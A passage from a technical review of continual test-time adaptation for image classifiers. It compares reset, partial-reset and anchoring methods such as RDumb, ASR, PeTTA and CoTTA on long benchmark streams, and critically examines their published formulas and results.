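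As a compromise, they also let the teacher follow the student for one round and then froze it. This raised CoTTA from 35.4% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C and RoTTA from 32.9% to 36.1%, but lowered AdaContrast from 40.4% to 38.4%. On one set of drawings and paintings, CoTTA fell to 49.1%, below the source model's 54.7%, presumably because its teacher had deteriorated before it was frozen. Choosing when to freeze is much like choosing when to reset, and an operator has no labels to guide either decision.

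*Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that the teacher's β should change during the stream. In its experiments, which adapted a model to one ImageNet-C corruption at a time, a high β was best on average, but the best value varied with the type and severity of the corruption. However, separate runs on single corruptions cannot show the slow failure over many rounds that is the main reason for freezing the teacher.

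### Anchoring with source data

A model can also carry over data from its training. *AR TTA* keeps a small memory of training images and mixes them into its updates. Those images have correct labels, so the updates depend less on the model's own predictions, though labels for clear images can't correct mistakes on foggy ones. *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (2026) avoids storing real photographs, which privacy rules or licences may forbid. Its method, DO-ALL, condenses the training set into a few synthetic images before deployment. During adaptation, it matches each test image to the synthetic image closest in meaning and uses that image as a stable reference, either by training on it again or by aligning the two images' features. DO-ALL can be added to existing methods, and the paper reports improvements on CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C and CCC. Both approaches need the training data before deployment,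 so an operator who has only the trained model can't use them but can still use ROID or the frozen teacher.

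## Resetting only when collapse threatens, and only some layers (2025–2026)

Weight mixing and frozen teachers restrain a model at every step, even when it is adapting well. A third approach lets the model adapt freely and resets it only when its predictions or weights look wrong. The most extensively tested method of this kind, ASR (Adaptive and Selective Reset) from Lim and colleagues, usually resets only some of the layers.

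### How concentrated are the predictions?

ASR looks for signs of class collapse. For each batch, it averages the logits of all the pictures and applies softmax to get one averaged prediction p. It then computes the "prediction concentration",

C = Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

C is the negative entropy of p, so it rises as the averaged prediction narrows to fewer classes. With 1,000 classes, C is −6.91 if p is uniform, −2.30 if p is spread evenly over ten classes, and 0 if one class has all the probability.

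SAR's recovery rule uses the average entropy of separate predictions, which doesn't show whether they favour the same class. If a model classifying cats and dogs gives its chosen class a logit of 2 and the other a logit of 0, each prediction has an entropy of 0.37, whichever class it chooses. When it predicts two cats and two dogs, both logits average 1, and C is −0.69, its minimum for two classes. When it predicts four cats, the cat logit averages 2 and the dog logit 0, and C rises to −0.37.

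Averaging logits instead of probabilities gives more influence to confident predictions, which Lim and colleagues regard as the main cause of collapse. Suppose three pictures have logits of 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and a fourth has logits of 9 and 0. Averaging the probabilities gives "cat" 0.45, which looks balanced, while averaging the logits and then converting to a probability gives 0.82. When Lim and colleagues averaged probabilities, accuracy on CCC-Hard was 0.69%. To test whether a few extreme logits could distort the measure, they made the logits vary over 15 times as much between pictures, and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

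Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between C and accuracy for ETA on CCC-Hard as evidence that C detects collapse. But C rises as predictions concentrate, so it should correlate negatively with accuracy if it detects collapse. Either the sign is wrong or the plotted quantity differs from the one they define. Even a correlation of −0.88 would be limited evidence that C gives an early warning, because ETA collapses on these streams and the correlation could mostly reflect the difference between a working model and a collapsed one.

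### When ASR resets

ASR compares C with a running average of its earlier values,

C̄ ← μC̄ + (1 − μ)C

and resets as soon as C exceeds C̄. For ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the average starts at −log 500, or −6.21, and returns to that value after every reset. The starting value is meant to be high enough to prevent resets while the average settles.

The rate μ depends on φ, the share of pictures in the batch that the adapted model and the source model classify differently:

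μ = 1 − 0.15(1 − φ)

At φ = 0.9, μ is 0.985. Lim and colleagues make the average move more slowly when the models disagree more, because they expect C to be less reliable under difficult conditions.

ASR's average is described as the normal level of C, but the algorithm updates it only after batches that don't trigger a reset. In those batches C is at or below the average, so the average can fall but not rise between resets. On a steady stream, the average falls towards the usual level of C until an ordinary fluctuation in C exceeds it and triggers a reset. For example, if C alternates between −6.48 and −6.52 while the model stays healthy, ASR resets the model after about 175 batches at φ = 0.9, or about 1,770 at φ = 0.99.

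ASR therefore acts partly as a timer, with an interval that depends on how much the two models disagree. This may not matter much, since accuracy improved in one test on CIN-C when Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold to allow more resets while the model was adapting correctly. They argue that any batch with concentrated predictions gives biased updates, so interrupting adaptation is useful even if the model hasn't started to collapse.

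### Which layers it resets

Earlier research on training with wrong labels found that the damage starts in the layers nearest the output. ASR therefore resets layers from the output backwards. For ResNet-50, the share it resets is

r = 0.5 + 20(C − C̄), up to a maximum of 1

With 15 layers, the rule gives:

| C minus its average | Share reset | Layers reset | Layers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 50% | 8 | 7 |
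| 0.005 | 60% | 9 | 6 |
| 0.015 | 80% | 12 | 3 |
| 0.025 or more | 100% | 15 | 0 |

A small rise in C is enough for a full reset. If the average C corresponds to an even spread over 600 classes, a batch whose C corresponds to 585 classes resets every layer. For the vision transformer, Lim and colleagues use a factor of 0.1 instead of 20, so C would have to exceed its average by 5 to cause a full reset. Nearly every time ASR resets that network, it therefore resets about half the layers.

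### A pull towards earlier adapted weights

To recover useful changes that a reset removes, ASR adds a penalty to the loss L₀ of the method it works with:

L = L₀ + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

This is EATA's penalty, except that the target θ̄ is a store of earlier adapted weights instead of the source weights. Fᵢ is the Fisher information from earlier batches.

Between resets, ASR keeps a plain average of the weights and of their squared gradients. A moving average would mostly reflect the last steps before a reset, when the model is most likely to be damaged. At each reset, ASR updates two stored values, θ̄ for the weights and F for the squared gradients, by combining 90% of the old value with 10% of the new average. Both start at zero, so as the method is written, the target θ̄ is only a tenth of the recent average after the first reset and about 65% of the typical weights after ten. The pull toward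 θ̄ is also weak at first because F is still small.

The penalty's strength is λ = 5φ², where φ is the fraction of pictures on which the two models disagree. λ is 1.25 when they disagree on half the pictures and 4.05 when they disagree on 90%. But disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. On CCC-Hard, the source model is right about 1.3% of the time, so a perfect model would disagree with it on nearly 99% of pictures. A collapsed model could disagree with it almost as often.

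Adding ASR to ROID raised the time per batch from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds, while RDumb's fixed resets added no measurable time. ASR used negligible extra memory.

### Results on long streams

Lim and colleagues added ASR to several existing methods and compared it with RDumb's full resets every 1,000 steps and with ReservoirTTA. The table shows ResNet-50's percentage accuracy, averaged over nine CCC streams per level.

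| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 20.9 |
| ETA with fixed resets (RDumb) | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 | 32.9 |
| ETA with ReservoirTTA | 48.9 | 42.0 | 1.2 | 30.7 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 | 36.7 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 35.1 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.9 | 40.9 | 13.7 | 35.2 |
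| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 38.8 |
| CMF | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 30.3 |
| CMF with fixed resets | 49.0 | 39.9 | 15.0 | 34.6 |
| CMF with ASR | 51.0 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 38.0 |

ASR had the best mean with each method. Its advantage over fixed resets was largest on CCC-Hard, at 6 to 7 points, compared with about 2 to 3 points on the easier levels. The paper's headline gain of 44% is the relative increase from 15.4% to 22.2% for ROID on CCC-Hard. CMF's moving anchor had worked well in short tests, but it was not enough on CCC-Hard, where CMF without resets fell below the source model.

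ReservoirTTA did better than ASR on some of the easier streams. With EATA, it scored 51.5% on CCC-Easy, compared with 50.4% for ASR. Its lead on CCC-Medium is uncertain because the paper lists identical scores for ReservoirTTA with ETA and with EATA on all nine streams, which is probably a copying error.

Better resets helped less on a vision transformer. ASR raised ETA's mean from 44.6% with fixed resets to 45.6%, and ROID's from 46.0% to 47.7%. Han and colleagues' ranked entropy minimization beat ASR on the easy and medium streams, with 66.2% and 58.0%, but fell below the source model on the hard ones.

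ASR raised PeTTA's mean accuracy from 21.8% to 23.4%, but on two of the slowest CCC-Medium streams it lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 19.6% and from 25.2% to 20.3%.

The recurring stream of four ImageNet-C corruptions gives better evidence that ASR preserves useful changes. Over 20 rounds, ROID's accuracy averaged 38.0% alone, 37.2% with fixed resets and 41.6% with ASR. With ASR, it rose from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last. ETA with ASR was less accurate than plain ETA for the first seven rounds but finished ahead, with 39.1% against 35.8%. Without the pull towards stored weights, ETA with ASR started just as low and reached 36.3% in the last round.

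On the recurring stream of clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches, ETA averaged 41.5% whether it used ASR or fixed resets.

ASR also kept its advantage when the corruptions on CCC changed at irregular times. On the irregular hard stream, where fixed resets had slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, ASR raised it to 21.6%.

### What makes the difference?

Lim and colleagues tested ASR with parts removed or replaced, using one stream per CCC level and ROID as the underlying method. They name their tuning stream as the one used in this test, but the figures match a different stream, which makes the test fairer.

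| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 49.7 | 40.2 | 11.8 | 33.9 |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.6 | 39.8 | 14.1 | 34.5 |
| ASR's other parts, reset every 1,000 steps | 16.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| ASR's other parts, reset every 10,000 steps | 49.9 | 39.7 | 15.8 | 35.1 |
| ASR's other parts, reset every 20,000 steps | 49.8 | 40.6 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| ASR's other parts, reset every 50,000 steps | 49.9 | 40.2 | 14.3 | 34.8 |
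| ASR's resets only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 19.4 | 37.3 |
| Full ASR | 51.2 | 42.4 | 21.4 | 38.3 |

Full ASR beat the best fixed interval by 2.4 points on average, 38.3% against 35.9%. The fixed-interval versions differ from RDumb, however, because they keep the pull towards stored weights and adjust it by disagreement. The paper also marks layer selection as active in them, but the formula for the share of layers depends on C, which these versions don't compute, so that share was presumably constant.

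The score of 7.7% is not evidence against resetting every 1,000 steps, because ROID with RDumb's full resets used the same interval and scored 34.5%. The failure must come from the parts that the variant kept. The pull towards stored weights is a likely cause, since it can bring back harmful changes after a reset removes them, but Lim and colleagues don't explain the result.

In the comparison closest to the original question, ASR's resets alone beat RDumb's by 2.8 points. This comparison still favours ASR somewhat, because RDumb's interval of 1,000 steps was tuned for ETA and not for ROID. In the same comparison, SAR's recovery rule lowered ROID's mean to 31.7%, and resetting after a large shift from the source data lowered it to 32.4%.

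Much of ASR's gain depends on keeping the early layers. With ASR's timing and other parts unchanged, fixed shares gave these mean accuracies:

| Share of layers reset, from the output | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 35.4 |
| 50% | 37.9 |
| 80% | 37.3 |
| 100% | 35.4 |
| ASR's changing share | 38.3 |

Always resetting the last half of the layers came within 0.4 points of resetting a share that changes, so most of the benefit doesn't require estimating how badly the model has deteriorated. Removing the pull towards stored weights made results only about half a point worse on these streams.

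ASR's timing may be less precise than the mean scores suggest. About 38% of its resets lowered accuracy in the following ten batches, compared with about 40% of RDumb's. ASR's harmful resets did much less damage, with an average loss of 2.5 points instead of 11.55, and the model recovered in 32 batches instead of 214. Keeping some layers probably explains part of this difference. If ASR's intervals are shorter, each reset would also have fewer changes to undo.

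### Label flips, entropy and divergence as signals

Other methods look for unusual change in the predictions. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, track label flips from one update to the next. In their method, ABR, each flip adds

c_new × (c_new − c_old)

to a total, where c_old and c_new are the confidences before and after. A picture that changes from "wolf" at 0.5 to "dog" at 0.8 adds 0.24. ABR smooths the total over time and looks for a rise from its lowest point. With L as the smoothed total and n as the number of steps since that minimum, it resets when

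(L − L_min)/n > β/√n, with β = 0.000002

The limit on the slope falls with time, so ABR can detect a slow rise after a long quiet period. But multiplying both sides of the published rule by n shows that, after 10,000 steps, a total rise of only 0.0002 triggers a reset. The single flip in the example adds far more than that. Either ABR resets very often or its code scales the total in a way the formula omits.

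ABR then moves the weights part of the way back:

θ ← λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ, with λ = L/(L + L_min)

If the total is three times its minimum, λ is 0.75. When the total is positive, every reset moves the weights at least halfway back, whereas ROID moves them 1% of the way back after every update.

In trials with one self-training method, Wang and colleagues found that resetting just after label flips began to rise worked better than resetting earlier or later. ABR beat RDumb on all their ResNet-50 tests. It scored 51.4% on CCC-Easy, 43.7% on CCC-Medium and 12.7% on CCC-Hard, against RDumb's 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6%. The gain on CCC-Medium is large, but the paper doesn't compare ABR with ROID, CMF, ReservoirTTA or ASR. It also doesn't report ABR's scores with fixed timing or full resets, so the gain could come from the timing, the partial resets or both.

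In *RDumb++*, Himanshu Mishra uses two simpler signals. One is the entropy of the predictions. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

which measures how far the current prediction p has moved from a reference prediction q. For each signal, RDumb++ keeps a running mean and standard deviation, and it resets when the latest value is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. If entropy averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, values above 3.5 or below 2.5 trigger a reset.

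Mishra tested full resets and "soft" resets, which move the weights halfway to their source values. The figures are percentage accuracies on CCC-Medium. The column headings give the number of images at each point of a transition.

| Method | 1,000 images | 2,000 images | 5,000 images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Entropy signal, full reset | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
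| Entropy signal, soft reset | 40.2 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| KL signal, full reset | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 |
| KL signal, soft reset | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 41.7 |

Full resets gained 2.1 to 2.6 points on average, which matches the 2 to 3 points in the abstract but is below the 3 to 5 points in the conclusion. Most of the gain came from the fastest streams. Soft resets gained almost nothing overall, and one version fell almost 5 points behind RDumb at the middle speed. Each run covered one million images, less than a seventh of a full CCC stream, so the results don't show whether the advantage lasts.

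Soft resets failed, but ASR's partial reset beat a full one. These results need not conflict, because ASR fully restores the layers nearest the output and leaves earlier layers alone, while a soft reset leaves half of the accumulated change in every layer.

### Streams of single images

ASR and RDumb++ both rely on batches large enough to judge the model's predictions. On CCC-Easy with four images per batch, ROID scored 25.6% with ASR, better than its 17.9% with fixed resets but worse than the unadapted model's 33.9%. Lim and colleagues expect continual methods to perform near chance with one image per batch, and suggest collecting images until there are enough for an update.

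*EBaR* (Ma and Qiao, 2025) centers on this approach. It makes a prediction for each image immediately, then stores the image in one of two small buffers. One holds two images with fairly certain predictions, and the other holds eight with uncertain predictions. When a buffer fills up, EBaR trains on its contents and empties it. For the uncertain images, it uses a contrastive loss, which doesn't need pseudo-labels.

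EBaR keeps a separate counter for each trained parameter. The counter rises by 1 for every image and by 100 times the parameter's relative change in each update. EBaR resets the parameter when its counter reaches 8,000, which takes 8,000 images if the parameter never changes and 4,000 if its relative change averages 0.01 per image. Large changes bring the reset forward whether they help or harm, so the counter isn't a test for collapse.

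The reset mixes the adapted value θ with the source value θ₀:

θ ← 0.01s · θ + (1 − 0.01s) · θ₀

where s is the number of images since the last reset divided by 8,000. Since s is at most 1, this keeps no more than 1% of the adapted value. The result is practically a full reset, although Ma and Qiao describe it as a way to keep useful knowledge. It's therefore surprising that adding this rule to the clock raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 42.7% to 44.3% in their tests.

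On easy CCC streams of single images, EBaR scored 50.6% with ResNet-50, compared with 47.6% for ROID, 41.3% for RDumb and 33.5% for the source model. Ma and Qiao gave the rival methods a moving window of 32 images, which they needed to work on these streams. EBaR used about 40% less memory than ROID with this window. The comparison may be unfair to RDumb, whose reset interval was tuned on batches of 64. EBaR's advantage also depends on small batches, since on ImageNet-C with batches of 64 it scored 48.8% and ROID 48.1%.

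### False alarms and missed failures

If a camera films only cars, C will be near 0 even if the model hasn't collapsed. Lim and colleagues argue that ASR can handle such streams because the running average rises to match the skew. But their algorithm only lets the average fall between resets, and each reset returns it to −6.21. With ResNet-50, a long run of cars would therefore trigger a full reset on every batch. This would effectively stop the training, though it wouldn't let errors accumulate.

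Lim and colleagues tested ASR on a CIN-C stream in which images of the same class tended to arrive together. ROID with ASR reached 49.1% accuracy, compared with 49.5% on shuffled images. PETAL's accuracy fell from 37.3% on shuffled images to 21.8%, but ETA's was 43.6% on both streams, so the classes were probably much less tightly grouped than in Gong and colleagues' stream, which was sorted by class.

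RDumb++ can raise false alarms even when the classes are well mixed. If the signal followed a normal distribution, 1.2% of its values would be more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean by chance. With one check per batch of 64, that would cause about 194 resets per million images, compared with RDumb's 15. Real signals aren't independent draws from a normal distribution, so the true number could be quite different. Mishra acknowledges that entropy and KL divergence may be unreliable when classes are severely imbalanced or pseudo-labels are noisy.

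Conversely, RDumb++ may miss slow damage. If entropy falls a little with each batch, the running mean falls with it, and no single value may look unusual. ASR is less likely to miss such damage because it compares C with an average that cannot rise, so a gradual increase in C soon exceeds it.

Some failures leave C unchanged. A model that swaps the labels for cats and dogs has the same C as an equally confident perfect model. ABR counts label flips, which might reveal when the swap happens but not the errors that remain afterwards.

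The triggers also add settings that an operator must choose without labels. RDumb adds one setting to ETA, the reset interval, while ASR adds at least seven. Lim and colleagues chose the main ones on 5% of one CCC-Hard stream (about 375,000 images). That stream is also among the nine in their CCC-Hard average, but leaving it out changes ROID's score with ASR by only 0.1 points. A more serious limitation is that the tuning stream uses the same kinds of corruption as the test, whereas RDumb's interval was chosen on separate corruptions.

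Small changes to ASR's settings made little difference, and the ResNet-50 settings worked on all the ResNet-50 benchmarks. But three settings differ by factors of 150 to 1,000 between ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, so an operator with a different network would have little idea where to start. The form of the equations matters too. Setting μ equal to φ gave 51.5% accuracy on CCC-Easy, slightly better than the published formula, but only 0.3% on CCC-Hard. An operator who tuned on easy conditions could therefore choose a version that fails on hard ones.

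## How periodic resetting fares in later comparisons (2024–2026)

RDumb won its first comparison on a benchmark its own authors built. Researchers working on rival methods have since tested resets on other streams. Sójka and colleagues ran RDumb on five long streams, where it had the best average accuracy with batches of 64 but not with batches of 10. Hoang and colleagues tested resets on recurring streams and found that they performed worse than PeTTA, though their version of RDumb differed greatly from the original.

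### Five long streams

Four of the five streams repeat a test set 20 times. The test sets are CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, DomainNet and ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The fifth is a CCC-Medium stream of 7.5 million images at the fastest speed. Sójka and colleagues mostly kept each method's published settings and did not retune them for the longer streams. The table gives accuracy in per cent with batches of 64, except in the last column, which gives the average with batches of ten.

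| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet | CCC-Medium | Average | Average, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Recomputed statistics | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 | 46.4 | 42.1 |
| Tent | 20.1 | 11.1 | 36.4 | 18.4 | 1.2 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| EATA | 61.6 | 43.3 | 49.2 | 61.9 | 36.3 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
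| SAR | 79.2 | 39.9 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 22.3 | 49.6 | 44.1 |
| RDumb | 81.1 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 37.0 | 53.3 | 46.2 |
| PeTTA | 83.7 | 36.9 | 42.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 8.3 | 42.7 | 16.9 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 23.6 | 50.4 | 48.8 |

With batches of 64, RDumb came first on only one of the five streams, CCC, by 0.7 points. CoTTA came first on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher came first on the other two. EATA beat RDumb on three streams, and RDumb has the higher average only because EATA did badly on CIFAR-10-C. Without that stream, EATA would average 47.7% and RDumb 46.3%.

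RDumb's main strength is consistency. It was the only method in the comparison that beat recomputed statistics on all five streams at both batch sizes. Its CCC score is close to the 37.7% that Lim and colleagues measured at the same speed, so the score doesn't depend on one group's code.

The comparison leaves out several strong competing methods, including ROID and ASR. In Lim and colleagues' tests on CCC, ROID without resets had a slightly higher average than RDumb, and ASR scored higher than both.

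### One pass against twenty

If resets work as intended, RDumb's accuracy on a short test should predict its accuracy on a long stream. Sójka and colleagues also report results for a single pass through each test set, so this can be checked. Each pair below gives the accuracy in per cent over one pass, then the average over 20 passes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet |
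|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 77.8 → 20.1 | 37.3 → 11.1 | 42.6 → 36.4 | 58.0 → 18.4 |
| EATA | 79.8 → 61.6 | 42.0 → 43.3 | 45.8 → 49.2 | 59.7 → 61.9 |
| SAR | 79.3 → 79.2 | 37.8 → 39.9 | 42.8 → 47.3 | 57.2 → 59.2 |
| RDumb | 81.4 → 81.1 | 40.0 → 41.7 | 46.2 → 47.5 | 58.9 → 59.0 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 → 56.0 | 36.8 → 52.8 | 42.8 → 50.5 | 58.9 → 45.6 |

RDumb's accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points, while CoTTA's fell by 26.2 points on one stream and rose by 16.0 on another. An operator could therefore have predicted RDumb's long-run accuracy from a single pass, but not CoTTA's. However, RDumb also loses most of the benefit of repeated exposure to the same conditions. EATA and SAR both gained more than RDumb on ImageNet-R and DomainNet.

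CoTTA's large gain on ImageNet-C did not hold with batches of ten, where its accuracy was only 3.8%. Changing how often it restores weights also didn't give a setting that worked on every data set. Raising the restoration probability from 0.001 to 0.1 increased its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 56.0% to 73.1% but reduced it on ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 29.0%. When Sójka and colleagues used labels to choose the best probability for each of the four repeated data sets, CoTTA averaged 58.1%, while RDumb averaged 57.3% on the same four without such tuning.

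Sójka and colleagues show that accuracy on ImageNet-C drops sharply after resets. Like Lim and colleagues, they object to these drops, arguing that a reliable method should perform steadily throughout. RDumb's average accuracy on that stream was still 1.3 points higher than that of AdaContrast with a frozen teacher, so the objection matters mainly where even a brief drop is harmful.

### Why small batches hurt RDumb

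Batch statistics are noisier with batches of ten images, which makes the task harder for every method that relies on them. But RDumb also lost some of the benefit of its training. Its average lead over recomputed statistics fell from 6.9 points to 4.1, while EATA's rose from 4.1 to 5.5.

The reset interval is a likely reason. An interval of 1,000 steps covers 64,000 images with batches of 64, but only 10,000 with batches of ten. Sójka and colleagues also reduced the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so the model should need about as many images as before to adapt. In Press and colleagues' earlier test, ETA peaked after about 12,500 images. If that figure carries over, RDumb was resetting the model before it had finished adapting. A longer interval might have restored RDumb's lead, but the comparison didn't include one.

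MEMO is the extreme case of frequent resetting because it returns to the source weights after every image. It averaged 40.8%, and on DomainNet it scored 53.2%, slightly below the source model. A full CCC stream would have taken an estimated 972 hours on one graphics card, so MEMO's CCC score of 19.3% comes from only the first 623,000 images.

### Resets on recurring streams

Hoang and colleagues tested resets on their recurring streams, where images of the same class arrive in runs. They call the method RDumb, but they reset RoTTA instead of ETA, because RoTTA can handle such runs. They also reset every 1,000 images, whereas the original RDumb resets every 1,000 batches.

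An interval of 1,000 images is very short for RoTTA. It allows only about 16 updates, and each update moves RoTTA's normalization statistics 5% of the remaining distance towards the new conditions. They have covered about 56% of the original distance when the reset returns them to their starting values.

Hoang and colleagues also tried two longer intervals, one as long as a single condition (the average length, for DomainNet) and the other as long as a full visit to all the conditions. An operator would not normally know either length. The table shows error rates in per cent on the twentieth visit.

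| Data set | Source model | RoTTA, no reset | Reset every 1,000 images | Reset after each condition | Reset after each visit | PeTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.5 | 70.3 | 32.4 | 26.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.5 | 84.5 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 35.8 | 35.2 |
| DomainNet | 45.3 | 85.3 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 44.3 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 99.6 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 67.5 | 60.2 |

Every reset schedule prevented RoTTA's collapse on all four data sets. PeTTA did better than all of them, but its lead depended on the reset interval. On CIFAR-10-C, it led by 9.4 points over the shortest interval and 1.4 over the longest. RDumb usually resets every 64,000 images, which is between the two longer intervals, so PeTTA's lead over that schedule would probably be one to three points. Resetting after each condition gave a high error on CIFAR-100-C, which is hard to explain because both shorter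 and longer intervals did better.

On ImageNet-C, PeTTA led by more than seven points because it kept improving after the first visit, which a model that resets after each visit cannot do. An even longer interval between resets would have helped RoTTA. Without resets, RoTTA's error was 68.3%, 62.1% and 61.8% on the first three visits, before it began to rise. Resetting after every third visit should therefore give an average error of about 64.1%, which is lower than all three schedules in the table but still higher than PeTTA's 60.5%.

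### PeTTA's two results on CCC

Hoang and colleagues also ran PeTTA on CCC for 80,000 steps, or about 5.1 million images. They reported average accuracies of 36% for PeTTA, 25% for RDumb, 17% for the source model and 5% for RoTTA. When Sójka and colleagues retested PeTTA, it scored 13.4%, below the source model's 16.8%, and RDumb scored 37.0%.

RDumb probably scored low in the first test because Hoang and colleagues used an altered version that resets every 1,000 images. They say they used this interval in all their other tables, so they likely used it for CCC too. PeTTA's best reported score is slightly below what RDumb achieved on CCC-Medium in three other studies.

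PeTTA's drop from 36% to 13.4% is harder to explain. The retest's longer stream can't fully account for it. If PeTTA had kept its 36% for the first 80,000 steps and then got every remaining image wrong, it would still have averaged about 25% over the full stream. Its accuracy also showed no downward trend in the original test. Batch size made little difference in the retest, where PeTTA scored 13.7% with batches of ten.

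Two other explanations are possible, but nobody has tested them. Sójka and colleagues may have changed some settings when they moved PeTTA's original code into a shared framework. They also used the fastest CCC stream, which may have been too fast for PeTTA, since it adapts slowly by design. Lim and colleagues measured 27.3% and 25.2% for PeTTA on two of the slowest CCC-Medium streams, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it. For now, PeTTA's stability is better supported on recurring streams than on CCC.

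### Does Tent collapse on CIFAR-10-C?

RDumb's lead over EATA depends on CIFAR-10-C, and the evidence conflicts on whether adaptation collapses on that data set. Press and colleagues ran Tent on it for 100 million images without a collapse, and *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found no collapse in 256 batches. But in Sójka and colleagues' test, Tent's accuracy averaged 20.1% over 20 passes, far below the source model's 56.5%.

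The two 2026 studies are easy to reconcile because both used a WideResNet-28 from the same collection of trained models, with the same optimizer and learning rate. The batch size in the 256-batch test isn't stated, but the reported accuracies fit batches of 64 and rule out the 200 used in the rest of the study.

| Setting | 256-batch test | One pass | 20 passes | 20 passes, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
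| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 0.00016 |
| Images per batch | probably 64 | 64 | 64 | 10 |
| Corruptions | 6 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Updates | 256 | 2,344 | 46,875 | 300,000 |
| Tent's accuracy | no decline | 77.8% | 20.1% | 39.0% |

The 256-batch test ended after about a ninth of the updates in a single pass, and Tent was still working well at the end of that pass. The middle two columns differ only in run length, so they show that a method that works in a shorter run can collapse in a longer one.

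Length can't explain Press and colleagues' result, since 100 million images are more than 30 times as many as in Sójka and colleagues' 20 passes. Several other differences might:

- **Learning rate.** This is the most plausible explanation, although the evidence comes from other methods. Sójka and colleagues removed RoTTA's teacher and trained the student on its own predictions for 20 passes. Accuracy was 21.9% at a rate of 0.0001, 51.6% at 0.00001 and 86.6% at 0.000001. They didn't vary Tent's rate in the same way.
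- **Batch size.** Tent's average over 20 passes was higher with batches of ten, but the learning rate changed too, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.
- **Order of the corruptions.** Alternating the corruptions destabilized Tent on CIFAR-100-C in Marsden and colleagues' tests. The same could happen on CIFAR-10-C, but this is a guess.
- **Network.** The two 2026 studies used the same kind, so they provide no evidence about its effect on Tent.

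Having only ten classes does not protect a model from collapse, so Press and colleagues' long stable run is not good evidence that Tent is safe on small problems.

EATA's stability in the 256-batch test also means little, because EATA was hardly training. Across the study's main tests, its accuracy differed from that of recomputed statistics by 0.09 points on average. The study kept the similarity threshold of 0.05 that EATA uses for ImageNet. With ten equally common classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32 to the recent average, so the filter rejects nearly every sample. In Sójka and colleagues' tests, EATA's accuracy on the same data set fell from 79.8% over one pass to 61.6% over 20.

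### Segmentation, speech and text

There is much less evidence about resets outside image classification. Sójka and colleagues ran their simulated driving test, which goes from day to night 20 times, at five learning rates but included no reset method. The source model's mean intersection over union was 58.4%.

| Learning rate | CoTTA, averaged teacher | CoTTA, frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4.9 | 21.6 |
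| 0.0025 | 33.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.00025 (usual) | 50.9 | 60.8 |
| 0.000025 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| 0.0000025 | 61.5 | 61.7 |

At the lowest learning rate, the averaged teacher's performance no longer declined and nearly matched the frozen teacher's. Slower learning was enough to prevent collapse over this stream, although part of the gain over the source model may come from recomputed normalization statistics. An operator without labels would still have to guess how low to set the rate.

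The closest comparison for speech is Lee and Chang's. CMF, which kept its updates, did only slightly better than SUTA, which was reset after every utterance.

*CTTA-T* studies text classifiers, which usually have no batch normalization. In the image tests, batch normalization supplies much of the accuracy gain, so RDumb's ranking and its reset interval of 1,000 steps may not carry over to text.

### When to reset, anchor or leave the weights alone

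Resetting is the safest choice among these methods when batches are large, classes are well mixed and the stream's length is unknown. RDumb's results on the five long streams and on CCC support this. But the reset interval has to suit the method and the batch size, and ASR's results suggest that resetting only some layers can work better.

Anchoring helps more when conditions recur, because the model can keep what it learned from them earlier. PeTTA's lead on recurring ImageNet-C streams is the clearest example. A frozen teacher is a simpler anchor and seems to tolerate a flawed source model reasonably well. When Sójka and colleagues corrupted the source weights with random noise, the versions with frozen teachers were no more sensitive to the noise than the original methods, and some were less sensitive.

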